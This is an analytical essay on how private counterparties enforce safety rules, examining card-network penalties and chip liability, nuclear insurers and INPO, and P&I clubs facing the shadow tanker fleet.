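Genesco, an American shoe retailer, disputed both the violation and the penalty after intruders got into its network. Visa first fined each of the retailer's two banks $5,000 in June 2011, according to eWeek. In January 2013 Visa imposed far larger charges. Genesco had promised in its contracts to cover such costs, and Wells Fargo took $12 million from its account while Fifth Third Bank took $1.3 million. Genesco sued Visa, and Wells Fargo assigned its own claims to the retailer.

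BakerHostetler's *Visa Loses Motion to Dismiss in Genesco Case* reports that Genesco, a retailer, said it had never violated PCI DSS because the standard did not require it to encrypt card data sent for authorisation. Genesco also said the forensic evidence showed that the intruders had compromised no accounts, so the charges did not compensate anyone for actual harm. Even after a forensic investigation, with $13.3 million at stake, the two sides could not agree on whether Genesco had violated the standard. An assessor will find such a rule hard to apply on an ordinary visit.

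In July 2013 the court refused to dismiss Genesco's case against Visa. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the court thought the charges might be an unenforceable penalty under California law because they might bear no relation to actual losses. It did not decide whether Visa had acted unlawfully.

Such a limit would matter for any enforcer that finds few violations. In principle, it can make up for a low p with a larger penalty. If compliance costs 20, a penalty of 40 is enough to deter violators when p = 0.5, and the penalty must be 80 when p = 0.25. But a court that allows the enforcer to charge only for actual losses may not let it double the penalty merely because it catches half as many violators.

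Even when card networks detect a violation, the merchant can sometimes avoid bearing the cost. Spec's, which runs dozens of liquor stores in Texas, was not compliant when attackers installed malware on its network, and Visa and Mastercard charged for the breach. Manatt's *Retailer Wins Lawsuit Against Its Merchant Processor* reports that a federal appeals court upheld a multimillion-dollar judgment in the merchant's favour because of the wording of its contract with its payment processor.

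### Chip cards and a rule without inspectors

Adoption of chips, which protect against counterfeit cards, was much easier for the networks to observe. A thief can make a working duplicate of a magnetic stripe because its data stays the same, whereas a chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless. In the United States, issuers generally bore the cost of counterfeit cards in shops until October 2015, when the networks shifted the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips. If the customer's card had a chip and the shop could only read the stripe, the merchant's bank paid and could pass the cost on to the merchant.

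The networks can apply this rule without sending an assessor to the shop. Each payment record includes a code for how the terminal read the card, and the issuer knows whether it gave the customer a chip card. When a customer disputes a payment, the banks can trace the loss to a particular card, terminal and date. For disputed payments, p is therefore close to 1, and it stays there all year because every payment is a new check. The networks also don't need to threaten to expel merchants. A merchant that loses $10,000 a year to counterfeit cards will buy terminals that cost $6,000 a year, while one that loses $500 may reasonably keep its old ones.

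Visa reported that, at American merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals, counterfeit fraud was 87 per cent lower by value in March 2019 than in September 2015. Visa had promoted the change, and its figure leaves out shops without chip terminals, to which some thieves probably moved. But the drop is plausible, because chips make copied cards much harder to use.

Visa and Mastercard were confident enough in chips to relax their inspections. Both excuse merchants from proving their compliance each year if at least 75 per cent of their payments go through chip terminals or they use certain other secure technologies. Under Mastercard's programme, an officer of the merchant must also certify that it doesn't store the most sensitive card data, has had no identified breach in three years and tests its plan for responding to one. The merchant must still follow PCI DSS.

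A rule that is easy to check protects only against the fraud it targets, and thieves can switch to other kinds. A chip does nothing when a customer types a card number into a website. The US Federal Reserve estimated in 2018 that fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on cards used remotely rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total went up. Online shopping was growing anyway, and the chip rule may account for only part of that rise. Mastercard's exemption covers merchants that sell mainly online only if they use other safeguards, such as replacing card numbers with tokens. Those without them must still prove their compliance through assessments and questionnaires.

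## Shared loss exposure: how nuclear insurers supervise plants

The chip rule worked largely because it changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. Shared loss exposure gives the enforcer or the operator's peers a similar reason to act, because they pay when the operator has an accident.

As a share of the damage, exposure is

e = X / L

where L is the total damage from an accident and X is what the enforcer pays after it has collected from its own reinsurers, the companies that take over part of an insurer's risk. The oil company that would bear half the cost of a spill had an e of 0.5.

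That share can change with the size of the accident. An insurer that covers the first $500 million of damage has an e of 1 if the damage is $400 million and 0.05 if it is $10 billion. It pays $500 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 billion, so it has a strong financial reason to prevent accidents but much less reason to stop a bad one from getting worse.

Testing for shared loss exposure means finding out how much the enforcer would pay after reinsurance and any legal cap, how much less it could expect to pay if the operator took more care, and whether that saving exceeds the cost of supervision. A party that bears losses may still be unable to supervise anyone. The health insurers in an earlier example pay for product injuries but don't know which products their customers buy.

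### Insurers, peers and a common reputation

An insurer saves money when its customers have fewer accidents, so it has a reason to send engineers to inspect their plants unless it has passed most of the risk to reinsurers.

Peers who must contribute after an accident have a similar reason to check each other's safety, and they usually know the work better than an insurer does. But each pays only a fraction of the loss, so each would prefer that somebody else did the checking. Ship liability clubs also share large claims among their members.

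Even without a contract between them, nuclear companies share losses when an accident at one damages the reputation of the others. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American industry's own safety body, describes nuclear power in *Member Services* as an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its undamaged reactors too, some for many years. No legal cap limits such losses. But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep each other's mistakes quiet, because a near miss doesn't hurt the industry's reputation if the public never hears about it.

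### Who pays after an American reactor accident

Reactor owners in the United States buy cover for harm to the public from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies. ANI issues the policies and handles the claims, and each member company pays a fixed share of the losses. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the shares for 2019. In a full loss on the $450 million policy of that time, the 23 members would have paid 66 per cent (about $297 million), the mutual insurer NEIL 27.1 per cent (about $122 million) and other reinsurers the rest (about $31 million). In 1998 the members had kept only 31.1 per cent of the risk, so they now have more reason to care how a plant is run.

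Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) belongs to the plant owners it insures and covers damage to the plant and the cost of long outages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, so the owner can make the reactor safe and clean it up after an accident. The NRC added this rule after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, only NEIL currently sells this insurance.

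NEIL's members can owe more than the premiums they have paid. AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, reports that NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, though it has never done so. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, so NEIL can collect what it demands. NEIL (2025) aims to hold enough money to cover two losses at the policy limit. The two insurers also share each other's losses, because American Nuclear Insurers runs a pool that reinsures part of NEIL's property cover.

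The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that governs compensation for nuclear accidents, provides a third source of money. If damage to the public exceeds the limit of the ANI policy held by the plant that had the accident, the owners of all large reactors share the excess. Each pays the same amount per reactor, called a retrospective premium because it is due only after the accident.

### The bill for another company's accident

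The NRC's figures of July 2025 put the ANI policy at $500 million for each site and the retrospective premium at up to about $158 million for each reactor. If that may not be enough, owners can owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million a reactor. The scheme includes 95 reactors, one of which has closed. A company with ten reactors would owe these amounts for an accident at somebody else's plant:

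| Damage to the public | Paid by the plant's ANI policy | Owed per reactor | Owed by an owner of ten reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | $158 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | $1.66 billion |

In the last row, the policy and the retrospective premiums together provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Owners would pay their share over several years. Arceneaux and colleagues put the annual limit for 2020 at about $20.5 million per reactor, when the basic premium was about $131 million, so paying it in full would have taken more than six years.

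The company that caused the accident pays the same per reactor as everyone else. If it owns one reactor and the damage is $10 billion, it owes $100 million in retrospective premiums, while a company with ten reactors owes $1 billion even though it did nothing wrong. A large, careful company therefore has good reason to worry about a small company that runs its reactor carelessly.

The large company may still lose money by acting alone. Suppose a $300,000 inspection would cut the chance of the $10 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. This would reduce expected retrospective premiums by $950,000 across the industry, but by only $100,000 for the owner of ten reactors and $10,000 for an owner of one. Neither would pay for the inspection alone. If all the owners split the bill by reactor, each would pay about $3,200 per reactor for an expected saving of $10,000.

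Insurers and INPO supervise the plants. The Price-Anderson layer does not organise such inspections, and it gives one owner no right to enter another's plant. Taking part cost a flat $30,000 per reactor in 2019, regardless of how well the plant was run.

### What the insurers' engineers can change

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) visit plants to assess risk, recommend ways to make an accident less likely or less severe, and help investigate claims. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* explains that these visits supplement those of the NRC and INPO, and that ANI stays in contact with both to avoid repeating their work. This coordination saves money but makes it harder to tell which inspector prompted a repair.

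A reactor's size and location affect its liability premium most. ANI then applies a credit or charge, called the Engineering Rating Factor, based on how the reactor's operating history compares with that of all the reactors ANI insures. This history includes releases of radioactive material and the plant's record with the regulator. There have been too few accidents for underwriters to calculate the right adjustment from past losses, so they rely mostly on judgment.

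Premiums and surcharges are small sums for a power company. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so an illustrative surcharge of 20 per cent would cost $220,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in that much in five and a half hours. An owner who rejects an engineer's advice in order to save money on repairs is unlikely to reconsider because of the surcharge, but may well follow the advice if doing so would prevent a week's outage.

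ANI also puts about 75 per cent of each premium into a reserve for claims and, ten years later, refunds some of it depending on the whole industry's claims record. Owners got back about 92 per cent of the reserve premiums they had paid in 2008, but only 21.5 per cent of those from 1989. The refund gives each owner a small stake in the others' safety, much as a mutual would, even though outside insurance companies supply the cover.

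### Why a mutual has more reason to prevent losses

An investor-owned insurer may not want the risk to disappear, because customers who face less risk buy less insurance. ANI's insurers and reinsurers keep the investment income on the reserve, and that income is about half of what they earn from these risks. By contrast, if safer plants mean fewer claims, a mutual's members benefit through lower premiums or larger distributions, and the mutual has no separate shareholders to lose business.

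NEIL also has the advantage of insuring the whole industry. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes AM Best as saying that NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage" in the country. Trout lists safety research and lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers can reduce losses. An insurer with many rivals would share the benefit of this work with them, because their customers would become safer too, but NEIL has few rivals.

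A mutual can also be lenient because its policyholders own it. The companies that would pay for a stricter rule have a say in whether the mutual adopts it, and the largest members may be the hardest to discipline. Members will also hesitate to approve a penalty that they might later face themselves.

The argument for mutuals rests more on these incentives than on measured results. The first nuclear mutual opened in the United States in 1973, and NEIL had largely displaced the rival American property pool by 2010, according to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*. That suggests owners preferred the mutual's terms, but perhaps only because it was cheaper. Nearly all American plants are in one mutual, so there is no similar group outside it whose losses could be fairly compared with theirs.

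### INPO and the pressure of other chief executives

The utilities founded INPO within a year of Three Mile Island. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant every couple of years, watch the work and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The reports are confidential.

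The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why proud and independent companies put up with this. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, many utilities ran a reactor much like a coal plant and aimed only to meet the regulator's minimum. One company owned Three Mile Island, but the public and Congress turned against the whole industry. Executives concluded that another accident anywhere could destroy the industry, so every company had a stake in how the others ran their plants.

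INPO used that fear to put pressure on individual chief executives. In Rees's account, its president presented the plants' grades to a meeting of the chief executives once a year, so the head of a poorly run company had to sit among colleagues whose businesses he was endangering. Candour was easier because most utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so a company that admitted a fault to its peers wasn't giving a competitor an advantage.

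Insurance added a financial incentive to this pressure. According to common accounts of the industry, NEIL insures only INPO members and lets INPO's grades affect premiums, but these accounts give few details about the exact terms or when each practice began. A membership rule keeps a company from leaving INPO, since it would lose the property insurance that the NRC requires, but a company can remain a member while running its plant badly. Premiums tied to INPO's grades would put pressure on that company too, by an amount that depends on the size of the surcharge. If NEIL adopted these practices years after INPO's first inspections, they cannot explain why companies cooperated at the start.

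The dates of the other payments suggest that reputation was the original motive. The master policy for retrospective premiums, which the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations) reproduces, took effect on 1 August 1977. Reactor owners were therefore already liable for each other's accidents before Three Mile Island, for up to $5 million a reactor, but had not created anything like INPO. They created it soon after the accident, and Congress raised the retrospective premium steeply only in 1988. They seem to have worried more about the industry's future and what the government might do next than about the premiums they might owe.

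### Did the insurers make plants safer?

American plants have improved a great deal since 1979. A typical reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and now averages less than one. Reactors ran at less than 60 per cent of capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90 per cent for most of this century. It is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed, because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, INPO began its inspections, and the insurers expanded their cover within a few years of each other and at the same plants. Owners also had their own reason to keep reactors running, since an idle reactor brings in no revenue.

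The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence than it looks. Arceneaux and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of core damage across all American plants is about 0.005 a year. At that rate, the chance of going 45 years without such an accident is 80 per cent. If the true risk were five times as high, the chance would still be 32 per cent.

ANI's refunds are also a poor measure of safety, though they rose over time. They depend on when claims are settled, and the litigation over Three Mile Island lasted until 2003. ANI also pays workers' claims for radiation injuries, which can occur without an accident.

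Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, compares liability and property premiums with key measures of plant safety and presents evidence that they are related. It is hard to tell whether premiums affect safety or only reflect it. ANI gives credits to plants with good operating records, so premiums and safety would be correlated even if no owner had ever changed anything to earn a credit.

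Better evidence would come from cases where only one enforcer changed what it did. Researchers could compare plants that had to pay a new insurance surcharge with plants that did not, just before and after the insurer introduced it. They could also compare types of equipment. NEIL pays for fires and breakdowns in parts of the plant that matter little for a radiation release and that the NRC supervises less closely. If losses there fell after NEIL tightened its standards, while losses on similar equipment it does not insure stayed the same, the insurer would deserve much of the credit. Such studies are difficult because grades and claims are confidential, and no published study appears to have separated the three influences.

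Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, is a rare case in which two of them can be seen acting at different times. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Because peer pressure succeeded only after the regulator had closed the plant, Rees treats the NRC's power as part of what makes INPO effective. One case cannot show how often INPO depends on that power, and plants that quietly obeyed INPO would leave no similar record.

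*Insuring Nuclear Safety*, a *Reason* magazine article written soon after INPO's founding, proposed abolishing the NRC, repealing the Price-Anderson Act and letting a standards body that reported to insurers enforce safety. The United States kept both the NRC and the Act, so nobody has seen how INPO and the insurers would perform alone.

### The objection to capping liability

Price-Anderson limits what owners pay and makes them share it. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that the cap leaves the public with much of the risk, and that pooling the rest gives an owner no incentive to consider the dangers of its own plant or site. The economist Heyes similarly argues that the law has largely freed individual operators from liability for damage outside the plant.

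ANI charges more for a reactor near many people or expensive property, so "no incentive" is slightly too strong. But the critics are right that the incentive is small. The average premium is about $1 million a year, and even doubling it would barely affect the choice of a site for a plant that costs billions. The retrospective premium is the same wherever the reactor stands.

Defenders of the law can answer that unlimited liability would not make a company pay money it does not have. An owner with $3 billion in assets is judgment-proof against a $10 billion claim, meaning it could not pay the full damages. Some owners also hold their reactors in limited liability companies, which GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined in 2004. A parent company does not normally owe such a subsidiary's debts. The retrospective premiums draw on the whole industry, so victims could collect far more than they would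 from one bankrupt owner. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that supporters also expect the scheme to pay more reliably, and perhaps faster, than ordinary lawsuits.

This answers the complaint about compensation better than the one about care. A scheme could make the industry cover a bankrupt owner's debts and still charge the owner at fault more than the others. The owner's remaining incentive to take care is the fear of losing its own plant. In the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island, that loss was larger than the liability loss. ANI's predecessors paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor, which never ran again, cost about $1 billion.

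Most precautions that protect the reactor also protect the people nearby, because both depend on keeping the core from melting. The cap does more harm with precautions that mainly benefit the neighbours, such as a stronger containment building or a remote site, which limit the damage after the core has melted and the owner has already lost the plant. If such a measure would cut the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion, the owners would still pay the same retrospective premiums, because both amounts exceed the cap.

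## Credible exclusion: how ship liability clubs refuse cover

A reactor owner who runs a plant badly owes the same retrospective premium as a careful one and stays in the scheme. A ship's liability insurer can go further and stop insuring the ship. Credible exclusion, the condition that owners believe such a threat and see no way round it, has three tests:

- The enforcer can afford to refuse, because the losses it avoids are worth more than the income it gives up.
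- Other providers will not take the operator in on similar terms.
- The operator cannot work without the service.

An insurer that cannot afford to refuse a ship lowers q, the chance of refusal, and a rival insurer or a lenient port raises W, the profit left after refusal. Concentrated leverage describes who controls the business today, but exclusion must also last when refused owners may look for a new insurer or set one up.

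Owners learn to ignore a threat that nobody carries out. If an insurer has a rule to drop any ship that fails a survey but has renewed every such ship for ten years, q is close to zero. Raising the premium is a weaker threat than refusing cover. Suppose a repair costs 20 and the insurer, which knows about the fault, adds 10 to the premium. The owner pays the 10 and sails with the fault. If the insurer instead withdraws cover, which cuts the ship's profit from 100 to 10, the owner makes the repair. Insurers often use price first. West P&I, a mutual, told shipowners that for 2026/27 it would adjust rates and terms for members with adverse records.

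### The clubs and their shared pool

West is one of the shipowners' P&I clubs. Twelve of these mutuals form the International Group of P&I Clubs, through which they share their largest claims and jointly buy reinsurance. According to the Group, its members cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

Measuring cover by tonnage gives more weight to big ships. Hilgenstock, Kravtsev and Pavytska (2025), in *Oil Spill Insurance and the Shadow Fleet*, looked up the insurers of about 14,000 tankers. They found Group cover for 58 per cent of all tankers, but for 83 per cent of those that can carry 10,000 tonnes or more. Small tankers often make short trips and can rely on local insurers.

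Suppose a container ship brings down a bridge and its owner owes $900 million. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year arranged through the International Group* (2025) gives the layers of cover for 2026/27. If no other claim that year has gone above $100 million, the payments are:

| Layer of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The ship's own club | $10 million |
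| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through the pool | $90 million |
| $100 million to $750 million | Hydra, the clubs' captive insurer | $103.6 million |
| $100 million to $750 million | Outside reinsurers | $546.4 million |
| $750 million to $900 million | Outside reinsurers | $150 million |

The clubs and Hydra together pay $203.6 million, so their exposure e is about 0.23. They would bear all of a $100 million claim. The main reinsurance continues up to $2.35 billion, with another $1 billion of cover above that. The clubs, however, limit cover for oil pollution to $1 billion per incident.

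Pooling gives each club a reason to care which ships the others insure, but it also weakens a club's reason to refuse a bad ship. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) puts the club's share of other clubs' pool claims at 7.63 per cent. A club that also paid that share of its own pool claims would bear about $17 million of a $100 million loss and leave $83 million to the others. If a ship has a 1 per cent chance of such a loss each year, insuring it costs the clubs $1 million a year on average, of which its own club pays about $170,000. A club that earns $300,000 a year from the ship would rather keep it. The Group reduces this temptation by linking a club's share of the pool to its claims record. West attributes its low share to its recent good record.

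Most clubs can easily afford to lose one ship. Georg Duncker's *P&I Report 2025/26* (2026) puts the clubs' combined tonnage at 1,482.9 million and their free reserves at $5.95 billion. The average club insures about 124 million tons, so a tanker of 80,000 tons is less than a thousandth of its business. An owner with 100 such tankers would make up 6.5 per cent of that business, so the club would have more reason to take that owner's threat to leave seriously.

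### How the loss of cover stops a ship

International conventions require a tanker that carries more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude, to have insurance or another financial guarantee against spills. Similar conventions cover spills of a ship's own fuel and the removal of wrecks. The insurer issues a document called a blue card. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, then issues a certificate if it decides the insurer can pay. A port can ask for that certificate and detain a ship that lacks one.

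A ship that loses a club's cover doesn't automatically lose its certificate. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, recommends that flag states accept blue cards they can verify with a Group club, and that they check the audited accounts, reinsurance and credit ratings of other insurers. Hilgenstock and colleagues found 129 insurers outside the Group that at least one of 15 flag states recognised. A rejected owner therefore has many places to apply, though few of these insurers could pay for a large spill on their own.

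The clubs enforce maintenance standards by threatening to withdraw cover. Their rules generally require a ship to stay "in class", meaning certified by a classification society, a body that inspects hulls and machinery. A club can also order a condition survey, often when an owner applies to insure an older ship or after a worrying claim. Its surveyor lists the defects, and the club can restrict or withdraw cover until the owner repairs them.

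### Moving to another club

An owner who dislikes a survey result can apply to the other eleven clubs, but the rules make switching less attractive. The International Group Agreement limits a new club's freedom to quote a lower premium than the ship's current club for the first year. Without that limit, an owner whose premium had risen because of bad claims could move the ship to a cheaper club. Club rules also commonly let clubs share survey reports with other Group members, so the owner can't easily hide a known defect.

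Leaving a club also costs money. Like the nuclear mutual NEIL, a club can demand more premium after a bad year, and an owner who leaves can pay a "release call" to settle that liability early. West set its release call for 2026/27 at 15 per cent, which would be $30,000 on a premium of $200,000.

The rule against undercutting looks much like price-fixing, and the European Commission has examined it several times. The Commission exempted the Group's agreements from the EU's ban on cartels in 1985 and again in 1999, largely because the clubs needed to share claims to offer such high cover. Before the second exemption, the clubs changed their rules so that they could compete on administrative costs. The Commission opened another investigation in 2010, partly over whether the agreements kept other insurers out of the market, and closed it in 2012 without finding an infringement.

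These reviews left the clubs more room to coordinate than oil companies have when they vet tankers. But each club still decides which ships to admit, so a club that needs tonnage can accept a ship that another has refused.

### Iranian oil in 2012

A European Union ban in 2012 showed how much losing cover affects shipowners. From 1 July, the ban barred EU insurers and reinsurers from covering shipments of Iranian crude. The Group's clubs insured more than 90 per cent of the world's tankers. Even the clubs outside Europe depended on the shared pool and on European reinsurance, so they could not take over the business. Most foreign tankers stopped carrying Iranian crude, including many whose owners were not subject to European law.

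Japan's response best shows the effect of insurance apart from the other sanctions. Japanese refiners still wanted Iranian oil but could not ship it without cover. Parliament passed a law that let the government guarantee up to $7.6 billion of liability per tanker, and the shipments continued. South Korea had no such guarantee and stopped importing for about two months, until Iran began to deliver the oil in Iranian tankers with Iranian insurance.

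Iran exported roughly 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 and 1.5 million in 2012. Lost insurance explains only part of that fall, because the EU stopped buying Iranian oil at the same time and American sanctions made it hard to pay for.

### Tankers that left the clubs

In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies allowed their insurers to cover a cargo of Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. A shipowner could follow the price rule and keep club cover, or give up the cover and carry oil that sold for more.

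Many owners chose to give up Group cover. According to Hilgenstock and colleagues, 29 per cent of the tankers that carried Russian crude in 2024 had it, compared with 91 per cent of those that carried only non-Russian crude. None of the tankers that moved more than 5 million barrels of Russian crude had Group cover. Among tankers that carried Russian refined products, 56 per cent did. The price cap on products such as diesel was so high that it rarely applied, so owners could usually obey it at little cost. Owners seem to have left the clubs mainly where the rule would have cost them money.

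Estimates of the size of this "shadow fleet" vary with the definition. S&P Global counted 940 tankers in May 2025 that had violated sanctions or were at high risk of doing so, up from 591 in April 2024. The share without P&I cover rose from 60 to 82 per cent, or from about 355 tankers to 770. The shipbroker BRS counted 1,140 shadow tankers in August 2025, over 18 per cent of the world's oil tankers, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*. In May 2026 another broker, Clarksons, estimated about 1,500, as reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Sanctioned shadow fleet oil tankers threaten environmental disaster, FT reports*.

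Some of these tankers have policies from Russian insurers, and others carry certificates that appear to be worthless. Hilgenstock and colleagues could identify an insurer for only 17 per cent of the shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in 2024. Even a genuine policy may not pay out. Several Russian insurers are under Western sanctions, so a coastal state might not be able to accept their money. Some policies also reportedly exclude cover for breaches of sanctions.

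A shipowner only needs insurance papers that the flag state and the ports at each end of the voyage will accept. A policy that would never pay for a spill can therefore meet the owner's needs as a substitute for club cover, but it wouldn't protect people on the coast.

Governments have tried to make such papers less useful. Twelve European countries said in December 2024 that they would check suspect ships' insurance certificates, the Atlantic Council reports, and several countries inspected and detained more of these tankers in 2026. Some ship registries also stopped accepting the tankers. In response, many tankers moved to Russia's own flag in late 2025 and early 2026, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, and Russian warships began to escort some of them. An owner can therefore operate without a club if a government is willing to take the club's place.

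### Who pays for a new insurer

A single rejected shipowner cannot realistically set up an insurer, but a large group can. Suppose a new insurer's reserves cost $50 million a year to maintain. Ten tankers sharing that cost would each pay $5 million a year on top of their expected claims, while 1,000 tankers would each pay $50,000. Clubs can therefore exclude a few badly run ships more credibly than they can exclude the many tankers that carry a major country's oil.

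But once a new insurer exists, owners whom the clubs reject for poor maintenance may also be able to use it. Sanctions may therefore have weakened the clubs' power to enforce safety rules, even on ships with no ties to Russia or Iran.

Governments are also backing substitutes. India has approved a domestic insurance pool with a state guarantee of about $1.4 billion, partly because sanctions or war can cut off Group cover, according to The Maritime Executive's *India Commits $1.4 Billion to the Creation of a Domestic P&I Club*. The pool's own capacity is expected to be only about $102 million, so it would rely heavily on the guarantee after a large spill. China also plans for its insurers to keep more of this risk, according to PortNews' *China unveils 17-point plan to retain more marine insurance risk*.

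China's main club may nevertheless join the Group. It insures 2,199 ships and applied in October 2026, according to PortNews' *Chinese P&I insurer bids to become International Group’s 13th club*. Membership would bring a large alternative insurer under the Group's rules on moving between clubs.

The sanctions cases are poor evidence of how clubs treat unsafe ships. Governments ordered the exclusions and chose the ships for their cargo or its sale price, not their condition. Because the law required the exclusions, the clubs also didn't have to decide whether to give up a paying member over a serious defect, which is the decision that matters most for safety. Clubs don't usually publish the names of ships they turn away for poor maintenance, and an owner who expects a refusal may never apply.

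### A wreck without a responsible owner

The tanker Caroline Bezengi shows what can happen when a ship outside the clubs has an accident. It was carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude when an explosion disabled it in June 2026, and it drifted for weeks before running aground off Oman. By August the slick covered almost 400 square kilometres, as AlaaElDin, Saul and Abnett (2026) reported in *Oman Says Spill From Grounded Shadow Oil Tanker Covers 400 Square Kilometers*.

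Salvors apparently offered to secure the ship while it was still adrift, which would have made the oil fairly easy to recover. The Maritime Executive's *Monsoon Weather Abates, but the Caroline Bezengi is Still Leaking Crude* suggests that nobody towed it because of the sanctions and the risk of a legal dispute over the cargo. The ship's insurance papers appeared to be fraudulent. A sanctioned Russian insurer later offered to pay for the salvage, but the British salvage company would need an exemption from the UK Treasury to take the money. Salvors had begun pumping out the oil by mid-November, according to PortNews' *British salvor Ambrey begins oil transfer from stranded Suezmax off Oman*.

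A mine probably caused the accident, so it is not evidence of poor maintenance. A club's policy would not have solved every problem either. According to a Reuters report cited in karat's *Nobody's Oil*, the international funds that compensate victims of oil spills declined to pay because they were treating the explosion as an act of war. The spill conventions also free a shipowner from liability for spills caused by acts of war. But the ship's last owner had dissolved in February, so Oman had no company to deal with when the tanker began to drift. A club would at least have known who its member was and had a reason to hire a tug.

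### Are club-insured ships safer?

Comparisons of detentions or casualties by insurer are scarce, but the ages and flags of ships give some indirect evidence. Hilgenstock and colleagues found that, among tankers that carried Russian oil in 2024, those with Group cover averaged 14.4 years old and the others 18.1. They also compared flags using the ratings of the Paris MoU, a group of maritime authorities that rates flag states by how their ships do in port inspections. Three quarters of the Group-insured tankers had a flag with the best rating, compared with 36 per cent of the others. More than half of that 36 per cent flew the Russian flag.

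These gaps don't show that the clubs make ships safer. The clubs may simply turn away old ships, or owners who plan to carry sanctioned oil may buy old, cheap ships because they might be seized. Either would produce the same figures even if no club had ever persuaded an owner to repair anything.

Exclusion can also make a ship less safe. In *Governments should address shadow fleet's safety issues in sanction rules*, Lin reports that blacklisted tankers lose access to maintenance as well as insurance in many parts of the world. The clubs' surveyors also stop inspecting them. Hansen, the head of one club, told S&P Global, "None of the P&I clubs are in contact with these vessels." A refusal improves safety if the owner makes repairs to regain cover, or if the ship stops sailing. If the ship keeps sailing with another insurer, it may be in worse condition than before.

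Some people in the industry expect a disaster. Anil Sharma, who runs a company that buys ships for recycling, told the Financial Times that more than half of the shadow fleet should probably be scrapped. He knows old ships well, but his company would profit from scrapping them. The lack of a major accident before June 2026 is only weak evidence against his view, because major accidents are rare. At the worldwide rate, a fleet of 1,000 tankers would have about one spill above 7 tonnes every two years, and very large spills are much rarer.

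Researchers could learn more by following individual tankers before and after they lose club cover and comparing them with ships of the same age and type that kept it. They would need to account for changes of route, because a tanker that stops calling at strict European ports may be detained less often even as its condition gets worse.

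## Are the four conditions enough? Cyber insurance, offshore drilling and the role of law

The four industries meet the four conditions to different degrees. The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence from each industry.

| Industry | Concentrated leverage | Observable compliance | Shared loss exposure | Credible exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker vetting | Partial: strict oil companies act on the same reports, but other buyers do not ask for them | Strong: an oil company picks the inspector, and others can buy the report | Partial: the shipowner usually pays first for a spill, but the charterer risks its terminal and reputation | Partial: a rejected ship can work for less strict buyers |
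| Card security | Strong: few shops can do without Visa and Mastercard | Weak for the general security standard, strong for chip terminals | Partial: banks and merchants bear fraud losses, and the networks decide how to divide them | Partial: a shared list warns other banks, but a bank that drops a large merchant loses its fees |
| Nuclear power | Strong: only NEIL sells the property insurance that the regulator requires | Strong: insurers and INPO send engineers to a small number of fixed sites | Strong: owners share losses through NEIL and retrospective premiums, and they share a reputation | Probably strong: an owner could not replace NEIL's cover |
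| Ship liability insurance | Strong: twelve clubs insure about 90 per cent of ocean-going tonnage | Partial: clubs survey mainly older ships and ships with worrying claims | Partial: clubs share claims above $10 million, but reinsurers pay most of the largest ones | Strong against one ship, weak against a large fleet with a government behind it |

Only nuclear power does well on all four conditions, and even there no owner seems to have tested the threat of refusal. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, explains that an owner that leaves INPO must show NEIL how it will get equivalent oversight. No owner had left by then, and the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss withdrawing cover from any owner that did.

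### An argument built on successes

The argument for the four conditions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Tanker vetting, card security, nuclear power and ship liability insurance largely meet the four conditions.
2. Counterparties in all four industries enforce safety rules.
3. Therefore the conditions explain the enforcement, and counterparties will enforce safety rules in any other industry that meets them.

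The table already weakens the first premise, since about half of its ratings are partial or mixed. The second premise is stronger because counterparties do inspect, charge and refuse operators, but there is little evidence that this prevents accidents.

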